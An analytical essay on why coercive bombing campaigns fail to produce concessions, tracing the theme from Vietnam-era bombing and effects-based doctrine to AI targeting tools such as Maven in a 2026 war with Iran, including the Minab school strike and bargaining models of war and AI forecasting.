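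Colonel Herman Gilster, another Air Force analyst, argued that deliveries did fall sharply in the last two dry seasons. He suggested that Hanoi may have invaded in 1972 because its stocks in the South were running down. If Gilster was right, the bombing cut supplies, but Hanoi responded by launching an offensive rather than making concessions.

### The enemy as a system

Colonel John Warden, an Air Force planner whose ideas shaped the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, modelled a state as five concentric rings, with the leadership at the centre. Around it were essentials such as electricity and oil, then infrastructure such as roads, then the population, and finally the armed forces. A planner would list the vital parts of each ring and attack as close to the centre as possible. In theory, an attacker who paralysed the leadership could leave much of the army alone.

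Warden described an enemy's war effort as its physical strength multiplied by its morale, and advised attacking physical strength because morale was too hard to predict. If physical strength falls to zero, the product is zero however high morale is. But destroying an enemy's ability to fight is brute force. Coercion has to work while the enemy can still fight, when the result depends heavily on morale, which Warden considered unpredictable.

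Effects-based operations began with the same campaign. David Deptula, the main author of its daily attack plans, argued that planners should start from the result they want and work backwards to the actions that would produce it. When aircraft attacked Iraq's air defence control centres, for example, planners asked whether each centre still functioned, not whether bombs had flattened it. This approach required far fewer bombs, and it worked because the attack's only purpose was to stop the centres from functioning.

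The method is less reliable when the desired result is political. In 1999, American aircraft dropped bombs filled with conductive fibre over Serbia. The first attack short-circuited power lines and cut off 70 per cent of the electricity supply. The effect on the grid was close to ideal, but Milosevic held out for another month.

US Joint Forces Command, which developed methods for all the armed services, tried to apply effects-based planning to whole societies. It added "system-of-systems analysis", which represents an adversary's politics, armed forces, economy, society, infrastructure and information as nodes joined by links. Military laboratories worked on software that would use such models to recommend courses of action. An engineer can check a link that represents the cable between a power station and a radar, but a link that represents the effect of a blackout on a cabinet's willingness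 to fight is a guess.

The doctrine of "shock and awe", which Harlan Ullman and James Wade set out in 1996, was more openly psychological. It aimed to overwhelm an enemy's perceptions so quickly that the enemy would lose the will to resist. This called for near-total knowledge of the enemy and the ability to shut down communications, transport, food production and water supplies. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Ullman predicted that Iraqis under such an attack would be "physically, emotionally and psychologically exhausted" within two to five days.

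Iraq's leaders did not surrender, but the invasion was an imperfect test of shock and awe because Tommy Franks, the American commander, disliked the term and did not regard it as the point of the air offensive. Some Iraqi soldiers later told reporters that the bombing had badly demoralised them, while staff at the US Army War College gave more credit to American technology and Iraqi incompetence. The doctrine had assumed that exhausting people would make their government yield, and the soldiers' accounts, even if right, do not show that it does.

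### How a map of dependencies becomes a forecast

Most of these models tend to lead planners into the same mistake. Analysts first map what depends on what, such as which power station supplies which headquarters, and work out what will stop functioning if a bomb destroys the station. They can check these predictions against photographs or intercepted signals. Planners then take three steps for which the model contains no evidence. They describe the lost functions as pressure on the leadership, assume that more pressure brings a concession closer, and treat the share of functions lost as a measure of progress towards one.

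The missing information is how much the target government values what it is fighting for, as the invented province from the discussion of coercion shows. Holding the province is worth 100 to the government, which has even odds of keeping it if it resists and would lose 10 by giving in. If attacks on the power grid raise the harm from bombing from 30 to 50, resisting is worth 0 and complying −10, so the government fights on. A second government with an identical grid and identical damage values the province at only 60. Resisting is worth −20 to it, so it concedes. An attacker could not tell from a map of the grid which government it was facing.

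People can make this mistake without a computer. In early 1964 Walt Rostow, the State Department's head of policy planning, argued that a credible threat to bomb North Vietnam's factories would make Hanoi restrain the guerrillas in the South, because Ho Chi Minh now had "an industrial complex to protect". Ford's *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam* describes how an interagency group examined and rejected the idea, concluding that Hanoi cared more about controlling all of Vietnam than about keeping its industry. Rostow was right that the factories were vulnerable, but he overestimated how much Hanoi would give up to save them.

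General James Mattis, then head of Joint Forces Command, rejected the same kind of reasoning in August 2008, when he ordered the command to stop using or promoting effects-based terms and concepts in training, doctrine and military education. He wrote that the idea was "fundamentally flawed", had far too many interpretations and was at odds with the nature of war, and that it "inflates a sense of predictability" well beyond what it could deliver.

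Defenders replied that Mattis was condemning a misuse of the method. Deptula denied that the method required complete knowledge of an enemy's intentions or ignored its human side. Two colonels, Carpenter and Andrews, wrote that the basic concept was useful until its promoters combined it with system-of-systems analysis and "an unworkable software engineering approach to war". Mattis reportedly said later that he had not meant to judge the Air Force's version.

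The two sides also disagreed about the 2006 war in Lebanon. One study partly blamed Israel's poor performance against Hezbollah on too much faith in effects-based ideas. Dag Henriksen of the Norwegian air force academy answered that Israel had no clear strategy and that no planning method could have made up for that.

The defenders are right that it is sensible to decide what one wants before choosing targets, and Mueller and Pape recommend the same. But to work backwards from a concession, planners must know what would produce it, and the method does not supply that knowledge. Mattis's complaint about false predictability therefore seems right wherever planners used a diagram in place of that knowledge. If trained staffs often made this mistake, the method's designers should have expected it.

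### The SIGMA wargames

The SIGMA games, which the Pentagon held between 1962 and 1967, used people in place of the guessed links in the diagrams. The Hoover Institution's *SIGMA I-64 Memorandum to Planning Group Members May 19, 1964* (1964) describes the April 1964 game as having three teams of about 15 players and two moves. The game used free adjudication, which means that umpires used their judgment instead of fixed rules to decide the result of each move.

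In that game the American team bombed North Vietnam, and the opposing team responded by sending more troops south. According to the CIA's history of the period, the United States then had to either expand the war and risk Chinese intervention or back down and lose prestige. In September a second game, SIGMA II, also ended in stalemate. Its players included McGeorge Bundy and General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The official playing the president sent Marines to South Vietnam on 26 February 1965 in the game's calendar, ten days before Marines actually landed there.

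Some powerful officials rejected the games. Ford, who took part in the April game, saw General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, furiously claim that it was rigged. Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, report that McNamara thought the games put human emotions above rational calculations of damage. But those emotions were part of the problem, and calculations of damage leave them out. George Ball, the under secretary of state, asked his superior, Dean Rusk, why the government was considering air attacks that a recent game had shown to be ineffective, and apparently got no answer. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results ever reached President Johnson.

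Playing SIGMA II did not necessarily change a player's mind either. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Chairman in Crisis* reports that in November 1964 Wheeler compared the situation to poker and argued that sudden, heavy bombing would make Hanoi fold. Johnson chose gradual pressure instead, so nobody knows whether Wheeler's plan would have worked, but Wheeler was very confident in it even though he had just seen bombing fail in the game. Johnson was more doubtful, and told his ambassador in Saigon that December that he had "never felt that this war will be won from the air". The decision to bomb thus combined some advisers' overconfidence with others' reluctance to accept defeat, and the game's sound forecast did not correct either one.

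Officials had some reason to distrust the games. The opposing team held out because its players decided to, and intelligence officers, many of them already sceptical about bombing, were well represented on every team. Other forecasts contradicted the games. According to the CIA history, an official intelligence estimate of October 1964 predicted that gradual bombing would make North Vietnam suspend its attacks in the South for a time. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented and correctly predicted more attacks. Leaders could choose the forecast they preferred because nobody had kept a record of which forecasters were usually correct.

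### How far the comparison with AI goes

Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025), in *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, trace today's AI targeting back to the sensors in Laos. They argue that this way of finding targets records that an enemy fights but leaves no room to ask why it fights. The comparison is convincing for tools that detect objects and rank targets. Better software might have found many more of the trucks in Laos, and the Air Force might have destroyed them. But the software would not have shown how few supplies Hanoi could manage with, or what terms it would accept. More complete targeting data could even have made American officials more overconfident, by making them think they understood the enemy better.

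The comparison is weaker for tools that forecast political behaviour. A seismic sensor records vibrations, while a language model can process speeches, party newspapers and diplomatic cables, which contain some evidence of what a government values. Analysis from such a model might have cast doubt on Rostow's belief that Hanoi would give up its war to save its factories. But the officials who examined Rostow's plan doubted this without a computer, so a lack of analysis was not the main problem in 1964.

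Modern models can also produce probabilities. Supporters of Warden's rings and of shock and awe gave no probability of success, so they could blame any failure on poor execution. Once a model has produced probabilities for enough campaigns, researchers can check its calibration. Software can replay a crisis hundreds of times with different assumptions, whereas each SIGMA game took nearly 1,000 hours of work. The replays would share any errors in the model, so agreement among them would be weak evidence. Forecasts of real events are a better test, and with a good record on them the SIGMA umpires could have given LeMay a stronger answer.

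## How AI systems produce targets and what they measure

By 2026 American forces had software that could find targets across a whole country, as the sensors of Igloo White had attempted to do along the roads of Laos. With its help they struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours. The software lists targets, suggests weapons for them and sorts damage reports. These outputs help a commander judge whether a strike will hit and disable a target, but they help little in judging whether a government will then give in.

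### From a commander's request to a strike

Target selection is mostly staff work, and armed forces had a routine for it long before AI. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* sets out the American version in six steps, following a description by Shashank Joshi of The Economist. The table adds what various reports attribute to the Maven Smart System, the main American targeting software.

| Step | Who does it | What Maven reportedly adds |
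|---|---|---|
| Ask for options in a particular scenario | Commander | Lists targets by type and ranks them |
| Build a database of thousands of possible targets, and a no-strike list of places such as schools | Intelligence staff | Combines sources and suggests targets |
| Match each target with a weapon | "Weaponeer" | Recommends munitions |
| Advise on the consequences of a strike | Lawyer | Possibly a first view on legality |
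| Turn the database into a war plan | Strategy and plans staff | Little so far |
| Issue air tasking orders for up to two days ahead | Operations staff | Finds the best-placed unit and drafts its route and weapons |

Maven therefore shortens the second, third and sixth steps most clearly. The claim about legality comes from the Brennan Center, which says the Pentagon is reportedly doing this. The software's reported contribution is smallest in the war plan, the step that should connect targets to the aims of the war.

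The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage with computer vision. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after employees objected, and the software company Palantir took over. According to Airwars, a London group that tracks harm to civilians, raids in Iraq were the first strikes for which the United States publicly said Maven's algorithms had helped find targets.

Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that the current system combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into a single picture. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that it replaced "eight or nine systems" and that a commander could now choose a target and assign a strike package to it by clicking on a screen. Staffs already had software to estimate blast effects and likely civilian harm, so much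 of the gain seems to come from putting the steps in one program.

Pentagon policy still requires people to select every target, but Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* argues that Maven lets staff move from a suggested target to a selected one faster than they can check the data. Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, fears that approval could become "a mere formality". Whether it does depends on how officers treat a machine's advice, which researchers have tested in experiments.

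### What Claude does inside Maven

Anthropic's language model Claude was added to Maven in late 2024, and accounts of its role differ. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. An earlier Decoder article, citing The Washington Post, reports that the system suggested hundreds of targets, with coordinates and an order of priority. Klare likewise describes commanders using the combined system to produce ranked lists of radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders.

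Forecast International disagrees, arguing that Claude coordinates Maven's other models and makes the system easier to operate, but does not directly recommend targets. Other models detect objects in satellite images, and much of the software that merges data and assesses damage is older than Claude. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, also describes a limited role for Claude, that of scanning and summarising documents.

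These accounts may be compatible. Most reports of suggested targets describe Maven and Claude working together, so the suggestions could come from other parts of Maven while Claude answers the commander's request and assembles the list. But Forecast International admits that its description of Maven's structure is partly speculative, and nobody outside the programme can verify which account is right. A summary can also affect a choice without recommending anything. If a model condenses forty pages on a site into one paragraph and omits a doubt, the officer may never learn of it.

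The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic from military work because the company refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. It has recruited OpenAI and others to replace Anthropic, so which systems perform which tasks in Maven may already have changed.

Israel used comparable tools in Gaza before the war with Iran. Its Gospel system suggested buildings and other structures to strike, and Lavender listed people it rated as likely militants. Responsible Statecraft reports that Israeli forces largely ignored Lavender's 10 per cent false positive rate, which may mean that one in ten people listed was not a militant.

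### Tempo and error

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. The White House says American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy in Focus, puts the total at 13,500 strikes and says Maven supported almost all of them. The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026) says US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, claimed to be generating 1,000 targets an hour. That rate would produce 24,000 targets in a day, nearly twice as many as American forces struck in 38 days, so the figure may be a mistake for the first day's total.

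The 86-second figure measures how fast bombs and missiles arrived, not how long anyone spent on a target. Central Command had listed many of the sites years earlier, and Albergotti's sources say that reviewers normally recheck such targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Still, a longer list leaves less time to check each target unless the number of reviewers grows with it.

Suppose that 95 per cent of the targets on a list are correctly identified, so that a list of 100 contains 5 errors and a list of 1,000 contains 50. If the reviewers have 500 working hours a day between them, they can spend five hours on each of 100 targets but only half an hour on each of 1,000. Suppose also that a five-hour review catches 80 per cent of the errors and a half-hour review catches 40 per cent. One error then remains on the list of 100 and 30 remain on the list of 1,000, so a tenfold increase in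 targets leads to a thirtyfold increase in uncorrected errors.

Better software could offset this. If Maven raised the accuracy of the long list to 99 per cent, the list would contain 10 errors, and the hurried review would miss 6 of them. The error rate would then be lower than on the short list (0.6 per cent against 1 per cent), but there would still be more wrong strikes in total.

All these figures are invented, because nobody has published the accuracy of the target lists for Iran. The nearest real numbers are Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times. Maven then identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and less than 30 per cent of the time in conditions such as bad weather. The data are old by the standards of AI and concern objects in images rather than finished target lists, so they are weak evidence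 about the error rate in Iran. They do show that human analysts also make many mistakes. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites a review of more than 2,000 incidents which found that misidentification caused half of the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan.

### The Minab school strike

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. The building had once belonged to a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's ideological military force. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the school stood less than 100 yards from the base and that a wall separating them appeared between 2013 and 2016.

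Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) describes how school staff called parents to collect their children after learning that bombs were falling on Tehran. One father picked up his 10-year-old son but left two younger relatives who were waiting for their own father. Ten minutes after driving away, he heard the explosions. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* estimates that between 170 and 264 pupils were still at the school. It reports that three missiles hit the compound, while a later account reports that two hit the school and its grounds.

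The reported death tolls also differ. Iranian state media first reported about 150 dead, then 168, but KEYT cites state media as reporting 168 children and 14 adults, which would total 182. Several American writers use 175. The best-supported count comes from Airwars. According to the Associated Press, Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and puts the total between 157 and 168.

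The American target database still listed the building as a military site. The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a tool that was not connected to the database. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry.

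The no-strike list should have been another safeguard. Wes Bryant, who used to work in the Pentagon's civilian protection office, told the Associated Press that officials knew the list was out of date and that staff cuts had stopped updates to it. Zhang (2026) reports in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* that the Pentagon cut Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm from ten people to one.

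Early accounts suggested that AI was probably not to blame. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and blamed "human error in wartime". Albergotti's sources agreed. They said the compound was probably a deliberate target, meaning one that staff select in advance and keep on a list, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argues that more AI might have prevented the strike, because software that compared old and new satellite images could have detected the new wall, and that even an ordinary internet search could have revealed the school.

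*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that drew on officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review. Erfan's newsletter is openly hostile to the Trump administration, but it relays specific claims. According to the findings, which emerged in September, investigators blamed outdated intelligence, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. Maven had condensed hours of work on target lists into minutes. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not do so for Minab. No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site.

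Palantir responded that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag errors that human reviewers have missed.

The March and September accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. People made the original mistake before the war. The September findings concern why nobody caught it, which seems to be partly because staff relied on Maven for a check it was not performing. It is harder to know what would have happened without Maven. A slower campaign would have given reviewers more time, but earlier, unhurried reviews had also missed the school.

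President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us." The full official findings could resolve some of this, but Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that the Pentagon would withhold them until after the midterm elections of 3 November. They were still unpublished on 26 November, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

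As far as anyone knows, the missiles hit the building that planners had chosen. The strike would have counted as a success in a tally of targets hit until someone checked what the building was. Iran's negotiators later called their team "Minab 168", and the national football team wore the number on pins at the World Cup. That does not prove that the strike made Iran less willing to concede, since its government would have looked for martyrs anyway. But if it did, the strike raised the count of targets hit while making a concession less likely.

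### Counting targets instead of concessions

The White House's figures for the first 38 days include more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. These figures cover hits, the first link between a strike and a concession. Damage reports add information about the second link, whether the hit disabled something. Neither contains much about the last two links, whether the loss matters to the leadership and whether the leadership concedes.

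Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that "leaders have conflated speed/scale with military victory" and had been surprised when wars such as the one with Iran did not turn out as they expected. He thinks an excessive focus on the number of targets struck has displaced the strategic thinking needed to achieve American aims. Joshi makes a similar criticism, which Defense One summarises as "operational excellence" without a "causal mechanism" connecting the targets to the war's aims.

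Target counts are probably attractive partly because they arrive so often. In the first day of the war, a commander could learn the results of more than 1,000 strikes. The commander learns only once, perhaps months later, whether the adversary has conceded, and may never be sure why. According to Klare, Maven can also turn damage reports into a new target list within minutes. Staff who work this way choose targets constantly but get hardly any practice at judging whether another target is worth striking.

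Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that AI tools helped American leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". That speed is an advantage in battle, where an enemy who cannot react loses aircraft and launchers. But in coercion the attacker wants the adversary's leaders to concede, and striking faster than they can agree on a response may destroy more without bringing a concession any sooner.

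Some armed forces assign people to consider the wider effects of a strike. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, explains that in British doctrine a legal adviser advises on whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser on whether to carry it out. A lawful strike might still anger a third party whose support a settlement needs, or divide a coalition. The policy adviser has no fixed rule to apply, so this judgement is much harder to automate than matching a bomb to a bunker.

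Feldstein's diagnosis is plausible, but the public evidence for it is thin. It is an outside expert's reading of how leaders thought, and no public document shows an official estimating the chance of Iranian surrender from a count of targets. The administration's frequent declarations of victory are weak evidence, because governments declare victory for many reasons. The Air Force was counting trucks as a measure of success in Laos half a century before Maven, so AI did not create the habit. AI may have made the counts larger, more detailed and faster to produce, and so more persuasive to someone already inclined to treat them as progress.

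### When the targets ran out

In July 2026 the United States bombed Iran daily for about two weeks to stop its attacks on ships in the Strait of Hormuz. Ynet's *CENTCOM chief urged halt to Hormuz strikes as targets ran out* (2026), citing the news site Axios, reported that Cooper, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), advised stopping because the campaign had exhausted most of its targets. O'Connor compares Cooper's advice with similar remarks by General Curtis LeMay about Korea and Donald Rumsfeld, then defence secretary, about Afghanistan.

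The campaign had nearly exhausted its target list, yet Iran was still attacking tankers in November, which shows how far output can differ from effect. Faster targeting can bring a force to the end of its list sooner. An air force that strikes 50 targets a day needs 100 days to work through a list of 5,000, while one that strikes 340 a day needs about 15. If damage was never going to produce a concession, the faster force finds out about twelve weeks earlier, unless its software keeps refilling the list with less important targets.

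The July episode is also evidence against a simple version of Feldstein's argument. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *CENTCOM Komutanı Cooper'ın, "hedefler tükendiği" için Hürmüz saldırılarının bitmesini istediği iddiası*, a Turkish account of the same Axios story, Cooper told Trump that the strikes had significantly weakened Iran's ability to attack ships and that further strikes short of full-scale war would serve no strategic purpose. Trump stopped the bombing that Friday. If the two anonymous sources are right, the commander with the most AI targeting support clearly distinguished hitting more targets from achieving more. Cooper's advice was not the only influence, since Ynet also mentions a shortage of interceptor missiles and Omani-led diplomacy.

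### What better damage assessment could change

Defenders of these systems can reply that AI also speeds up battle damage assessment, the judgment of what a strike destroyed and how that affected the adversary. Quick and honest assessment could show leaders much sooner that a campaign is failing.

Good damage data can even help leaders judge the later links, by removing an excuse. Suppose a leader gives a 60 per cent chance to the theory that destroying most of an adversary's launchers will make it concede. If the theory is right, there is a 70 per cent chance of a concession by the time 80 per cent of the launchers are gone. If it is wrong, the chance is 10 per cent. The launchers are destroyed and no concession comes. By Bayes' rule, the leader's confidence in the theory should fall from 60 to about 33 per cent:

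0.6 × 0.3 / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9) ≈ 0.33

Suppose the damage reports are so poor that the leader thinks the bombing may barely have started to work. The chance of a concession that early is perhaps 15 per cent if the theory is right and 5 per cent if it is wrong. If the adversary does not concede, the leader's confidence falls only from 60 to about 57 per cent, so the leader can go on believing that the next thousand targets will be decisive.

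The correction works only if the leader has decided beforehand how much damage should be enough. Otherwise, the leader can respond to each disappointing week by raising the number of targets required, and will then use accurate assessments to plan the next round of strikes without ever testing the theory behind those strikes.

It also requires people to do the checking. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is not whether a human or a machine decides but "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". The Pentagon has been cutting some of the staff who did these checks for civilian harm. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that it also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work.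 The assistant may get through cases faster, but without good records it will be hard to check whether its assessments are right.

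## Why an adversary's response is hard to forecast

Even with perfect damage reports, an attacker would have to forecast a decision that the adversary's leaders may not have made yet. A useful forecast specifies the demand, the deadline and the planned strikes, and estimates the chance that the adversary will comply with and without the strikes, because only the difference between the two is a reason to carry them out. AI systems now forecast many political events about as well as the best human forecasters. Coercion is harder to forecast, and some of the difficulty would remain however much data the systems had.

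### Private resolve

More data on an adversary's missiles, fuel and foreign currency helps analysts estimate how long it is able to resist, but is much less useful for judging how long it is willing to. Its leaders know that better than anyone else and have reasons to hide it.

The standard account of why rational governments go to war instead of making a deal comes from *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995). Because war is costly, there are deals that would leave both sides better off than fighting. In Fearon's example, two sides are dividing $100. If they fight, each spends $20 and has an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each side on average, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. Fearon calls the set of such deals the bargaining range.

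Governments sometimes fail to reach a deal that would avoid war because neither can trust the other to keep it. The explanation that matters most for forecasting is that governments have private information and gain by misrepresenting it. A government with little will to fight can get better terms by pretending to have more. A government with a new weapon may hide it so that the enemy cannot prepare. If an attacker demanded less from any government that vowed to fight to the end, every government would make the vow, and the attacker would learn nothing from it.

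In July 1914, Germany had to judge whether other powers' threats were bluffs. The Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and it had little effect. The German chancellor also avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, partly because he did not want to reveal how far Germany was backing Austria. A language model could have summarised every cable in Berlin without revealing which threats were bluffs.

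Actions are better evidence of a government's intentions when they are expensive or risky. For example, a government that does not intend to fight is less likely to mobilise its army. Fearon points out that such signals are convincing largely because they create a real risk of war. Intercepted private conversations may help more, and AI can sort far more of them than analysts can, but they can reveal only what leaders have already decided or discussed.

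### What more data would leave unsolved

An adversary can also react to the forecast itself. Suppose a model predicts concessions from the tone of state newspapers, because governments usually soften it before they concede. An adversary that learns this can soften its newspapers to win a pause in the bombing without intending to concede, and the tone then stops being a useful predictor. North Vietnamese troops similarly deceived American sensors by playing recordings of truck noise. More data from before the adversary adapted would only increase the model's confidence in a pattern that no longer holds.

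An adversary's response is also hard to forecast because there are few past cases. Horowitz and Reiter studied 53 attempts at coercive bombing, of which 36 per cent succeeded. Even if these were a random sample, which they are not, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 23 to 49 per cent. A planner who used only the ten most similar cases would have a margin of error of roughly 30 percentage points either way. Historians can learn more about each old case, and a simulation can generate thousands of new ones, but how often the simulated governments concede depends on the designers' assumptions or the model's training.

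The strike may also change who makes the decision. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) includes a timeline of the war's first week, in which Iran's supreme leader died on 28 February and Mojtaba Khamenei had succeeded him by 3 March. A forecast based on the old leader's decades of decisions was then about the wrong person. Data on possible successors would have helped, but nobody had a record of how the new leader behaved as head of a state under attack.

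### Mutual optimism

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two countries disagree about their relative strength. If each is optimistic about its chances, there may be no deal that both prefer to fighting. Suppose side A thinks it has a 0.8 chance of winning a war against side B, while B puts A's chance at 0.5. The winner takes a stake worth 1, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, whether or not it wins. A expects 0.7 from war, so it will not accept less. B expects 0.4, so it will concede at most 0.6.

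The table compares this with two other invented cases. B's beliefs and costs are the same in all of them.

| Invented case | A's estimate of its chance | Cost of war to A | Least A will accept | Most B will concede | Possible bargain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 | None |
| Less optimistic A | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.60 |
| Less optimistic A, cheaper war | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.60 | None |

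No bargain is possible when the gap between the two estimates exceeds the combined cost of war. In the first case, the gap is 0.3 and the combined cost is 0.2. Reducing A's estimate to 0.65 shrinks the gap to 0.15, which makes a bargain possible. In the last case, A is no more optimistic, but a bargain is again impossible because A's cost of war has fallen. Precise weapons and fast targeting could lower that cost without changing any leader's estimate of victory.

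When the estimates differ, at least one side is wrong, but it need not be the attacker. If A's true chance is 0.8, A is right and B is overconfident. The Russo-Japanese War of 1904 roughly fits this pattern. Fearon recounts that Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. It could not simply announce this, because Russia would have had no reason to believe it.

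AI on both sides could narrow such gaps. Fearon notes that analysts in different countries may draw different conclusions from the same facts because war is so complex. If both governments ran similar models on the same satellite images and the same history, their estimates might converge. They could also converge on a wrong number if the models shared an error, but the shared estimate would still help them reach a deal.

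AI seems more likely to widen disagreements about military strength than to narrow them, at least while the capabilities are new. A program that finds hidden missile launchers is harder to display than a tank division, and demonstrating it may show the adversary how to evade it. Each side would know what its own software could do but would have to guess about the other's. Rivals also train their systems on different secret data. AI may do more to narrow disagreements about matters that both sides can observe, such as the state of an economy.

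Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, object that rational opponents should not stay optimistic. They imagine Alice and Bob, who each roll a die, see only their own number and decide whether to bet on having the higher one. The bet goes ahead only if both agree, and each pays a small fee if it does. A naive player would bet on a 4, 5 or 6. But if Bob bets only with a 4 or more, Alice can at best tie if she has a 4, so she should stay out. Bob can reason the same way about Alice, which leaves each player betting only with a 5 or 6. The same reasoning then rules out a 5. Two players with 6s would tie and lose the fee, so nobody bets. Similarly, a government that sees its opponent getting ready to fight should infer that the opponent has encouraging information, and should lower its own estimate.

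This proof assumes that either side can always bring about a settlement on its own. Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), reply that a government cannot impose peace on an opponent that expects to gain more from war. It has to offer enough for the opponent to accept peace, and it may not know how much that is.

An example with invented numbers shows how their model works. A government does not know whether its opponent is strong, with a 0.7 chance of winning a war, or weak, with a 0.4 chance. War again reduces each side's expected payoff by 0.1, so a strong opponent will accept no less than 0.6 of the stake and a weak one will accept 0.3. Offering 0.6 guarantees peace and leaves the government 0.4. Offering 0.3 leaves it 0.7 if the opponent is weak, but leads to a war worth only 0.2 to it if the opponent is strong. The low offer is better on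 average whenever the chance of a strong opponent is below 60 per cent. If that chance is 50 per cent, a rational government makes the low offer and accepts an even chance of war.

Slantchev and Tarar call this mutual optimism because war requires both a government hopeful enough to make the low offer and an opponent that knows it is strong. Fey and Ramsay (2011) still disagree. In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, they argue that when either side can start a war alone, mutual optimism is neither necessary nor sufficient for war. Much of this dispute is about what counts as mutual optimism. In both sides' models, an opponent's willingness to fight is evidence of its strength. A leader who keeps an AI system's original forecast after the adversary rejects an ultimatum is therefore ignoring important evidence.

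Suppose, using the same invented numbers, that the government has a better forecasting tool, which correctly identifies the opponent as strong or weak 80 per cent of the time. If the government initially thinks the two are equally likely, the tool cuts the chance of war from 50 to 10 per cent. But if it initially thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the opponent is strong, then without the tool it would make the generous offer and avoid war. With the tool, it makes the low offer whenever the result is "weak", and the chance of war rises from zero to 14 per cent.

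The government is well calibrated in both cases, and the tool makes it better off on average. It becomes overconfident only if it treats the tool's result as certain. In the second case it would then expect every low offer to succeed, but the opponent would reject 37 per cent of them, because strong opponents are so common that many of those the tool identifies as weak are really strong.

### How well AI forecasts political events

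By late 2026 the best AI systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions about future events. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. It found no statistically significant difference between the superforecasters and systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. On questions drawn from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters.

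The results of live tournaments are similar. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to be statistically significant. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer. But an AI system won the site's seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

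In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now considers AI forecasters close to top human performance (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville 2026). He works with an AI forecasting company, but the tournament results support his newer view.

Parity on ForecastBench is less certain. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the test compares improving AI systems with human forecasts from a single round in 2024. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, but the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

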